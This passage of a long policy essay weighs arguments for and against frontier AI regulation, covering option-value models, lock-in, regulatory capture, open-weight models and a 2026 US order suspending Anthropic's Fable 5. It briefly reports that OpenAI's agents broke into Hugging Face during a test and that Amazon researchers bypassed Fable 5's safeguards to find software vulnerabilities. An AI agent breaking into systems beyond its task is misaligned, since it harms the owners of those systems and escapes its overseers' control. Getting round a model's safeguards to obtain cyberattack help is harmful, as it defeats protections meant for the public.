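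The case for permissionless innovation rests mainly on history. New technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, and the American government's hands-off treatment of the early internet looks wise in hindsight. Libertarians cite nuclear power as a warning against regulation. Winter and Bullock accept that regulation kept nuclear power from being cheap, and that the air pollution it could have prevented has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people.

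Their main objection also comes from nuclear technology. Almost nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. Libertarians who oppose all new rules for advanced AI therefore usually assume, often without saying so, that it will never be comparably dangerous. Permissionless innovation is the better default if that assumption is right, but existing law and voluntary standards are plainly inadequate if it is wrong.

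Competition between countries complicates the choice. Law & Liberty warns that licensing would help America's rivals overtake it, and Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the total risk while authoritarian states kept developing AI. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the willingness to give up safety oversight for dominance, and argues that national security requires stronger regulation. Like other objections to delay, the concern about falling behind is a much stronger argument against licences than against reporting duties.

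### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

After the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011, Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating, fossil fuels replaced them, and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* that people used less energy because of the higher prices and that more of them died in very cold weather.

The economists compared the deaths from higher electricity prices with those from the accident. The evacuation caused an estimated 1,232 deaths. Nobody had yet attributed a death directly to radiation, and projections put the eventual number of radiation deaths at 130. If the study's estimates hold for the whole country, higher electricity prices probably killed more people within four years than the accident did. World Nuclear News, an industry news service, used that comparison in its headline, *Japan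 nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds* (2019). The abstract of the later version of the study, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, omits the comparison.

Closing the reactors could only prevent future accidents, so the deaths attributed to the shutdown should be compared with the deaths those accidents would have caused, not with Fukushima's. On these figures, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than one accident of Fukushima's size every four years to save lives overall. Japan had run commercial reactors since the 1960s and had suffered one of that size. Unless a much worse accident was likely, the shutdown probably caused more deaths than it prevented. Most of the deaths attributed to the accident also came from a precaution, the evacuation, although staying would have exposed people to more radiation.

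For AI, the study is good evidence that withdrawing something people depend on can kill them. It is weaker evidence about rules made before anyone understands the risk, because engineers had studied reactor accidents for decades and Japan acted after a disaster. Withdrawing an AI model from hospitals or power companies might cut off people who rely on it, but holding back an unreleased model does not.

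### Laws that outlast their reasons

Lock-in occurs when a law outlasts the reasons for it, or when people use it for purposes lawmakers never intended. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) makes lock-in part of a broader case against relying on governments to reduce AI risk. He argues that politicians gain little from preventing harm beyond their borders or after their terms end, but a good deal from military technology and from favours to small, well-organised groups. So a government that regulates private AI will still build military AI, just as governments restricted civilian nuclear power while racing to make bombs.

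He thinks even successful advocacy can go wrong. His example is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which binds the federal government and which American environmentalists won at the height of their influence. The law now obstructs clean energy. According to Tabarrok, oil and gas projects have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack, and highways have exemptions that high-speed rail lacks. For certain projects, an environmental impact statement takes an average of three years to complete, according to an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation.

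NEPA is an uncomfortable example for supporters of disclosure laws because it is largely a disclosure law. It makes federal agencies study and publish a project's environmental effects but does not forbid harmful projects. It causes delay because an agency must finish the study before it acts, and opponents can ask a court to find the study inadequate. Tabarrok aims his comparison at proposals to issue permits for AI models, but it would apply equally to a disclosure law that let outsiders delay a release by challenging the paperwork.

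Tabarrok posted his essay on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, and readers disputed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, replied that supporters of regulation already know it often goes wrong, but support it because they expect an unregulated race to end worse. At a minimum, he wanted companies to be required to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project, and to publish a written safety case that the public could criticize.

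Another commenter asked why anyone who distrusts politicians for thinking short-term would rely on companies chasing quarterly profits. Tabarrok answered that a company's value today includes its expected future earnings. A retiring farmer, for example, avoids exhausting the soil because that would lower the price of the farm. This argument covers losses that owners will bear but not harm to everyone else, and Tabarrok concedes that private incentives are also badly flawed.

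The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave Tabarrok more support. He thought rules strict enough to satisfy the most worried people had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe themselves, either through totalitarian control or because governments proved worse than companies at making AI safe.

Tabarrok shows that governments regulate badly in some predictable ways and that a good law can lead to bad regulation later, but not that most good laws do. NEPA is only one case, and the Clean Air Act or the ban on leaded petrol would have made regulation look better. Winter and Bullock mention another success, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited ozone-destroying chemicals and reversed the damage to the ozone layer.

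### The EU postpones its own rules

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, attaches extensive duties to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards setting out how companies could comply weren't ready. On 27 July, six days before the deadline, an amendment postponing the duties took effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for some duties, 2 August 2028.

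The episode supports the critics' complaint about premature rules. Lawmakers set a compliance date before anyone had worked out what compliance would involve, and companies that prepared early spent money to meet a deadline that then moved. But the episode also counts against the strongest version of the lock-in argument, because the legislature loosened the law before its duties took effect.

Postponing duties loosens a law only modestly, though, because they remain on the books. The same amending law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, so reopening a statute can add rules as well as relax them. The delay applied to uses of AI rather than to frontier models, over which the EU has separate enforcement powers. Winter and Bullock point out that the rules for those models are rigid in a different way. Regulators can update many details of the Act,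 but the statute itself commits them to regulating models rather than the companies that make them. As a result, it is often unclear whether somebody who modifies a model has created a new one with its own duties.

Congress may find it harder to change course. Winter and Bullock report that only 27 of the bills it passed in 2023 became law, so they would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition. They admit that this gives unelected officials more power. An early version of SB 1047 did something similar. Lawmakers probably added the fixed $100 million threshold to reassure start-ups that the law would never reach them.

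A law that blocks AI regulation can also be hard to reverse. In 2025, a budget bill in Congress included a provision that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed the provision partly because they thought Congress would be unlikely to reverse it, however the technology developed.

### What the economic models say

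Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more. Economists have begun to model it for AI, and their advice depends heavily on how they assume society learns.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back, and a more capable technology will do more damage. A sector should adopt it only when

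*today's gain > μ × λ × η × the loss from being stuck*

where μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever come, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Every year without a disaster lowers μ, so adoption spreads gradually and then speeds up.

In their example, they set μ at 20%, the average wait for a disaster at 20 years, η at one half, and the damage at one to five times a sector's output. Twenty years without a disaster then lower μ to about 8%. If the old technology grows at 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

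A technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly, but only if it could do large, irreversible damage. Faster growth makes such a disaster worse. It also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay matters less. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

Companies in this model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is a "regulatory sandbox", which bars the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaves the others free. In the model, some version of this policy always does better than no policy, but it leaves part of the knowledge problem unsolved because officials have to know which sectors are dangerous. *Robust Technology Regulation* considers a regulator who doesn't know how society will learn about the risks. For that regulator, a simple policy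 that combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on experimentation gives the best guarantee against the worst case.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the case for delay depends largely on one assumption. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about harms as time passes, no matter how little people use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning". In his own two-period model, people discover harms only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

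Suppose AI yields a benefit of 1 a period but does harm of 5 if it is dangerous, and the chance that it is dangerous is 30%. Full adoption loses 0.5 on average in the first period (1 − 0.3 × 5). It also reveals the truth, so society can keep AI in the second period if it is safe and drop it otherwise. With future benefits discounted by a tenth, that is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63 today, and adoption comes out 0.13 ahead. Without learning, society should adopt only if the chance of danger is below 20%. With learning, the limit rises to about 32%. (Gans's draft gives a higher limit, because its formula has a minus sign where this calculation needs a plus.)

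Much depends on whether society can drop the technology later. For each case, Gans compares first-period adoption with what would be best if nobody could learn anything. An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for some pessimists |
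| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Frontier AI fits more than one cell. Testers can check in a laboratory whether a model gives expert help with a pathogen, but only wide use shows how millions of people will behave with it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that the public has downloaded, which is a reason for more caution about releasing downloadable models. Laboratory testing can also cause harm, as the breach of Hugging Face showed.

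In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) leaves out learning and asks how much danger is worth accepting for higher living standards. He models a society that runs an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. The society should stop running it once the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, exceeds the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 1%, the ratio is 10, so the society continues until rising wealth lifts the value of a year of life from six to ten years of consumption.

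How long the society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 1%. With logarithmic utility, a standard assumption under which extra consumption loses its appeal slowly, the society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is one in three. With a somewhat greater aversion to risk, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, it should never start in either case. Jones describes the 1% and 2% figures as made up, so the useful result is how much the answer changes between them.

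Jones finds an exception for medicine. If AI also lengthens lives, even cautious people should accept large risks, because the gains and losses are then both measured in years of life. In a comment on Tabarrok's essay, Matthew Barnett made the related point that about 0.7% of people die each year, so he would want a one-year pause to cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points. That threshold is probably too high, since it assumes AI would have prevented every death during the pause.

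In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers spending to reduce the risk rather than stopping AI development. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

### A two-period example

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a risk is severe, in which case it costs 100 in each of two periods. A strict rule removes the risk but costs 15 a period. Disclosure costs 1 and shows, before the second period, whether the risk is severe. The government can still impose the strict rule for that period.

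- With no rule, the expected cost is 10% of 100 in each period, or 20 in total.
- The strict rule costs 15 twice, or 30.
- Disclosure costs 1, plus an expected harm of 10 in the first period, plus a 10% chance of needing the strict rule in the second, which adds 1.5. The total is 12.5.

Disclosure comes out ahead by 7.5, which is the option value minus the cost of disclosure. It has the lowest cost of the three options if the chance of a severe risk is between about 1.2% and 25%. Below that range, doing nothing costs less, and above it, the strict rule does. Disclosure beats doing nothing as long as it exposes a severe risk in more than about 12% of the cases where there is one.

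The example assumes that nobody learns from the harm itself. If the harm in the first period were obvious and the government responded at once, having no rule would cost only 11.5, slightly less than disclosure. Many ordinary product defects fit this description. Catastrophes are different because they are rare. Suppose a severe risk means a one-in-ten chance each period of an accident costing 1,000. The expected harm is still 100, but the first period will probably pass without an accident, so people will learn little from it. Having no rule would then cost about 19, even if the government responded promptly to any accident.

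Now let the harm in the first period be 300 instead of 100, perhaps because an early accident would be irreversible:

| Policy | First-period harm of 100 | First-period harm of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20 | 40 |
| Strict rule in both periods | 30 | 30 |
| Disclosure, then a strict rule if needed | 12.5 | 32.5 |

The strict rule becomes the better choice once the harm exceeds 275, because the information would arrive too late. So people who want binding standards now may still value learning but expect the first accident to be very bad.

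In the second case, the government could do better still by imposing the strict rule and the disclosure duty together, then repealing the strict rule if the risk proved mild. This fourth policy would cost 15 + 1 + 1.5, or 17.5. It works only if developers can learn how serious the risk is while the rule is in force, as in Gans's laboratory, and if the legislature then repeals the rule. The EU's postponement gives limited reason to expect repeal, and NEPA gives none.

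### Keeping the option open

The example assumes that a government can produce a competent strict rule as soon as it learns that it needs one. *Radical Optionality* is largely about how to give governments that ability. Winter and Bullock argue that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that waits for proof of danger will act late and clumsily. They would start now on reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing of models and better pay for technical staff, but hold off on rules about how companies build AI.

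They think governments should spend almost without limit on this preparation. If AI may change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a measure with a 95% chance of being useless can still be worth funding. The argument depends on such a change being a real possibility within ten years, and it covers only public money. Their example of the light burden they would put on developers is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. It would have required about five companies to send the Commerce Department one email every few months.

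Waiting for a better bill also has a downside. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) is sceptical of AI regulation in general. But he finds it puzzling that writers who expect large-scale AI disasters and favour targeted laws against them so often oppose the targeted laws that legislators actually propose.

Libertarians object that a government with the capacity to regulate will use it. Winter and Bullock call this concern legitimate and admit that they can't rule out abuse. They rely on oversight by elected politicians, and they leave wider emergency powers off their list because a government could use them against its opponents. Their reply is stronger for whistleblower protection than for reporting duties, since a hostile official can use detailed reports to pick a target.

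We can quantify the objection in the original two-period example by supposing that disclosure sometimes leads to a strict rule even though the risk is not severe, perhaps because an alarming report frightens legislators. The risk is not severe 90% of the time, and each needless rule costs 15. If a fraction *q* of these non-severe cases lead to a strict rule, the expected cost of disclosure is 12.5 + 13.5*q*, which reaches 20, the cost of doing nothing, when *q* is about 56%.

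A disclosure law could therefore be worth having even if it caused a fair amount of overreaction. If disclosure cost 5 instead of 1, the limit would fall to about 26%, so a first law that costs less can also tolerate more mistakes later.

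## Whether regulation protects the firms it covers

Companies often help write the rules that will cover them, and may bend those rules to serve themselves. This is called regulatory capture, and in 2026 it became one of the most common charges against AI regulation. The break-even calculations don't account for it, because they assume that a disinterested government writes the rules.

### How capture works

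The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that small, well-organised groups win favourable rules by lobbying the legislators responsible for their industry. If a rule costs 100 million consumers $1 each and gives five companies $20 million each, each company would gladly spend a few million dollars to get it, while no consumer would give up an afternoon to stop it. This kind of regulatory capture doesn't require bribery. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) observes that capture often grows out of routine contact, because regulators of a complicated technology depend on the companies' expertise.

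Companies can also gain from somebody else's campaign. The economist Bruce Yandle called this "Bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited because they could sell illegally while the shops were shut. The two groups didn't have to conspire, and the Baptists were sincere. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere but thinks the resulting rules would still favour large companies.

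A rule can protect large companies even if nobody lobbied for it, because compliance has fixed costs. Mark Zuckerberg admitted this in 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes him as saying that following more rules is something "a larger company like ours inherently just has the resources to go do".

The size of the effect depends on the bill. Suppose an outside audit costs $5 million a year. For a much more expensive case, take Anthropic's contract with the consulting firm Accenture, which will evaluate it for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That averages $200 million a year. If every company had to pay the same amount, the cost as a share of revenue would be:

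| Annual revenue | $5 million audit | $200 million programme |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 400% |
| $600 million | 0.8% | 33% |
| $6 billion | 0.08% | 3.3% |
| $65 billion | 0.008% | 0.3% |

A large company could even profit from the expensive version. If it keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, taking $400 million of business from weakened competitors would cover the $200 million cost, and $400 million is 0.6% of $65 billion. But the right-hand column overstates the problem, since a smaller company with fewer models would presumably need less evaluation.

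Capture can also make rules too weak. Wei, Ezell and colleagues warn in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that it could undermine safety and fairness as well as innovation. A company might well prefer a law that holds it to loose standards while burdening other firms with heavy paperwork.

### The accusation in 2026

In an essay published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the leading developers to slow down together and asked Congress to require transparency and outside audits. He also offered outside evaluators desks in Anthropic's offices, and within a day Sam Altman committed OpenAI to do the same.

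Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column on a conservative website, treats the call for regulation as a bid for protection by two dominant companies. It argues that audits are a fixed cost that a start-up can't absorb, while liability grows with what a product does and so would cost Anthropic more. It adds that Amodei's essay didn't mention liability. Amodei did write that government mediation would be helpful "for antitrust reasons", which the column takes to mean that competitors could not otherwise legally discuss how fast to move. Another Townhall column predicts that rules "only the largest labs can afford" would turn today's leaders into "permanently protected incumbents".

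Nick Gillespie complained in Reason in June that AI regulation was stupid and self-serving, and that consumers would "end up getting screwed". But he was writing about federal controls that he thought Anthropic and OpenAI might dislike, so his complaint only partly supports the theory that the companies get the rules they want.

Critics also object to the likely auditors. Amodei's essay named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as a suitable evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative says part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describes the AI safety field as a creation of Amodei and his associates. Such ties are a good reason for somebody other than Anthropic to choose Anthropic's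 auditors, though they don't show that METR's findings are wrong.

Amodei had answered the general charge in a post on X in August, after David Sacks repeated it on a podcast. He said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. For example, the government testing it has advocated would be more rigorous for the most capable models. He also rejected the assumption that regulation always concentrates power. He argued that courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does, even if they can feel stuffy and elitist, and that fair procedures could similarly limit the power of AI companies. Amodei had pointed out in an earlier reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), that tens of thousands of start-ups are Anthropic's customers, so it has no interest in harming them.

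The reply about customers is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic could want many start-ups to build products on its model and still want none to train a competing one. The reply about smaller competitors is easier to check, because it depends on what the proposals contain.

### Whether newcomers have to comply

Most start-ups would not have to comply with the rules Anthropic has supported. California and New York exempt them from the heavier duties, and Anthropic says it proposed an early version of California's exemption. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its stricter federal proposal of June 2026, would cover a developer only if it trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

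The critics have a stronger case about well-funded challengers. The research test would cover a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on research and has nothing yet to sell. That closes a gap in the state laws, but a $200 million evaluation programme would take a fifth of the laboratory's research budget. A company that has just passed $500 million in revenue would have a similar problem, though perhaps not for long, because successful AI companies grow quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025. At that rate, a challenger with $500 million in revenue would reach $3.5 billion in nine months, and a fixed cost would fall to a seventh of its former share of revenue. A company that grew slowly would bear the burden for much longer.

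Ball warns that a rule based only on a model's characteristics will eventually cover smaller firms, because today's frontier model soon becomes an ordinary one. A revenue test prevents this as long as legislators keep it. Anthropic's proposal would have the criteria reviewed at least once a year, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A review could raise the thresholds as the industry grows, or lower them.

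Other proposals fit the accusation better. The federal charters Representative Jayapal has proposed would apply to any AI firm valued at $1 billion, and investors often value a start-up at that much when it has little revenue.

Fixed costs also can't explain why regulation would harm Meta, the company Townhall considers most exposed. Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, while Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 through 2025, so Meta could pay for audits more easily. If regulation would hurt Meta's open models, it must be because of what the rules require.

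### Who backed which rules

For several years, large developers did not campaign together for strict rules, as they should have if such rules were simply good for them. Large parts of the industry fought California's SB 1047 in 2024, as AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* recounts. OpenAI was among the opponents, while Anthropic was "ambivalent", in Amodei's word, and objected that the bill's size threshold was too low. OpenAI had also lobbied in Europe to keep its GPT models out of the AI Act's "high-risk" category, according to *reverse regulatory capture*, a post on LessWrong. That lobbying looks much more like an attempt to get weak rules for itself than an attempt to burden its rivals.

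Anthropic then supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in 2025, and said it would prefer a single national standard to many state ones. Amodei wrote in August 2026 that six months earlier, most of the industry was still pushing Congress to preempt all state regulation with no federal approach to replace it.

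OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's position during 2026. Its blueprint for a federal law includes evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). On 9 September, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* finds the timing suspicious, because Lehane wrote that a "policy window" was open and OpenAI intended to use it.

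The change is consistent with capture, but there are other explanations. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and a company that expects regulation anyway has reason to ask for a version it can accept. The R Street Institute counts that defensive motive as a form of capture, but that definition is so broad that it covers almost any company that takes part in lawmaking, regardless of what the law requires.

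People connected with the leading developers also funded opposing campaigns in the 2026 elections. Public First, a political group backed by Anthropic, Amodei and other supporters of AI safety, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter rules. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Both figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A central dispute between the two sides is whether one national system should override state laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

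The largest named donors to Leading the Future included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million. The founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation) reports that in September 2026 Brockman withdrew from a further $25 million donation. His personal donations are not OpenAI's policy, but it would be odd for him to pay so much to defeat rules he expected to protect his company.

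About a fifth of the combined spending went into one Democratic primary in New York. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, the architect of the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost, but Scott Wiener, who wrote California's laws, won a House seat with Public First's help. Of Public First's 17 congressional candidates, 10 won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but the second figure is weak evidence of influence because many of those candidates held safe seats.

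This record contradicts the claim that AI companies acted as a cartel to buy the rules they wanted. It doesn't rule out self-interest by Anthropic, which has consistently supported regulation and helped fund candidates who favour it. Even the full $63 million would be only about 0.1% of Anthropic's $65 billion in annualised revenue, so the spending could reflect either conviction or a cheap investment.

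### Gains to companies and gains to the public

Even if a rule benefits Anthropic, critics still have to show that it harms the public. Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, objects to inferring the harm from the benefit, since a danger can be real and also commercially useful to the company warning about it. She would ask who could afford to comply, and whether the rule would restrain the leading companies or hold back the next competitor.

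The history of American meat inspection supports her. Critics cite it as a classic case of capture because the big Chicago meatpackers wanted federal inspection. European countries had restricted American meat over sanitary concerns, and inspection, which began in 1891, reopened those markets. When Congress strengthened the system in 1906, the packers mainly fought over who would pay. They won, so the Treasury kept paying for inspectors while smaller competitors had to meet federal requirements. Malone News takes this account from the economist Patrick Newman and concludes that a law presented as a restraint protected the largest companies. But European governments lifted their restrictions because of inspection, which suggests that it gave buyers useful information and so had public value even though the packers profited from it.

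A company's extra profit also doesn't measure the harm a rule does to society as a whole. Suppose a rule weakens competition enough for the leading developers to charge customers $1 billion more a year. That moves $1 billion from customers to developers, which people may reasonably think is unfair. Society as a whole loses the compliance costs, the value of purchases that customers no longer make at the higher price, and the better products that missing competitors would have made. If those losses come to $500 million and the rule prevents $2 billion in expected harm, the rule is still worth having, though one that prevented the same harm without raising prices would be better.

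Competitors that never enter the market could be the largest part of that loss. The R Street Institute reports that five or six companies have taken turns leading the field, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. A rule that ended this competition would do a great deal of damage. Regulation can keep competitors out, as it did in the American airline industry. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry to that industry and, as Townhall notes, never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years. The state frontier laws don't give officials the power to keep a competitor out, but a licensing law would.

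### Howard's objection to restricted access

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made a different argument about concentration, which would apply even if compliance were free. He made it in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues.

Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never help someone do harm. A regulator who insists on safe models will therefore push developers to keep the full model private and offer the public a restricted service, such as a chatbot. People with the full model can also study its internal workings, retrain it for new purposes and use it to build its successor. Their lead grows, and everyone else depends on what they choose to offer. Governments and large companies could still train their own models, which Howard thought would cost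 around $100 million, and criminals could steal one, but ordinary people would not have access to the most powerful technology in the world. People seeking power would also try to control any board that licensed development.

Howard preferred to regulate how AI is used, especially in high-risk fields such as medicine, and to require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure. He also wanted powerful models to be open because he thought that most people would use them to create and protect, and that society is safer when many defenders have good tools than when only a few do.

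Howard held that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The Hugging Face breach, which began in a test, has since provided a counterexample. Howard could reply that a test is a use, but then rules about use have to cover work inside the laboratory, which he wanted to avoid. His trust in the majority is also better justified for software flaws, which defenders can repair, than for a pathogen, where one attacker might be enough.

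The argument still matters for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Townhall puts them about four months behind the best closed models. Developers of open models can't meet some duties that closed developers can. Ball notes that they often can't monitor how people use their models, and that users can remove the safeguards, frequently with little computing power. A law that required every developer to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model would therefore come close to banning open release, even without mentioning it. Even Meta couldn't use its profits to comply. Slower approval could also hurt open models. If it took two months longer for them than for closed ones, a four-month gap would become six.

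*Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) argues that this is what Anthropic wants, because open-weight models threaten its business. Amodei says he favours rules that leave room for these models while dealing with their particular risks, and supports testing them as they approach the frontier. He also doubts that they spread power widely. Running a strong model takes many chips, so in his view open weights mostly shift power to whoever owns the most computing capacity, which is largely the same companies.

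Amodei's point about computing power is only a partial answer to Howard. A university or small company that rents enough chips to run an open model can examine and modify it without asking a competitor's permission. Restricting open models would take that away. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the model is. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models probably outweighed their added risks, but he expected that this could change. A duty to publish a safety framework avoids the problem because both open and closed developers can comply.

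### Designs meant to limit capture

Size thresholds have the most direct evidence behind them, because companies below the threshold avoid the cost. But a sudden jump in obligations at the threshold discourages growth, as with the French firms. Charging for oversight in proportion to revenue would soften the jump. A levy of 0.3% would collect $195 million from a company with $65 billion in revenue and $1.8 million from one with $600 million. Anthropic's proposal already ties fines to global revenue, but each developer would still have to hire its own evaluator.

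To make any single regulator less worth capturing, Ball would have the government authorise several private auditors to compete. Developers could choose to sign up with one, and those that met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Competition should make it harder for one group of donors or companies to control all the auditors, but it also lets developers look for the most lenient one. The R Street Institute offers credit-rating agencies as a model of private oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, however, those agencies competed for fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. Ball's plan includes safeguards to stop auditors from competing by lowering their standards, but a simpler safeguard would be for the government to assign auditors to developers.

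Specific, published criteria make favouritism easier to detect. The Civil Aeronautics Board awarded routes according to "public convenience and necessity", a standard vague enough to justify refusing almost anyone. If the criteria are specific, a rejected applicant can show a court that it met them. Publishing them does little, however, if the large developers wrote them, and the R Street Institute expects lawmakers to depend on those developers' expertise when drafting them.

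An expiry date would force legislators to vote again to keep a rule, so one that mainly protected incumbents would lapse unless its supporters could defend it. Renewal would also give every lobby another chance to change the rule, and Leading the Future has said it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign. We do not yet have direct evidence on how any of these designs affects competition between frontier developers. California's law has been in effect only since January 2026, which is too short a time to show whether fewer challengers are reaching the frontier.

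## What governments do when no rules exist: the Fable 5 order

Libertarians fear regulatory capture, in which companies use the state for their own purposes. They also fear that officials with power over AI will, in the name of safety, punish companies they dislike, reward their friends or influence what models tell people. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that retaliation is a particular risk with AI because people use it to produce speech. He compares a licensing agency for AI with the FDA, which he says can order extra reviews of drugs for political reasons.

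This is a reason to oppose a law only if officials would lack the power without it. In June 2026, the United States had no federal statute on frontier AI, yet the government got one of the world's leading models withdrawn from all users within hours.

### A voluntary review

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The three bodies had the same 60 days to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted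 partners.

Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Under the version he signed, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

The disclaimer only stops officials from using that section to justify a licence. It leaves them every power they have under other laws. The order's closing provisions expressly preserve those powers and state that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court.

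### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes an order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for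 everyone but kept its older models available.

Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that let them use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

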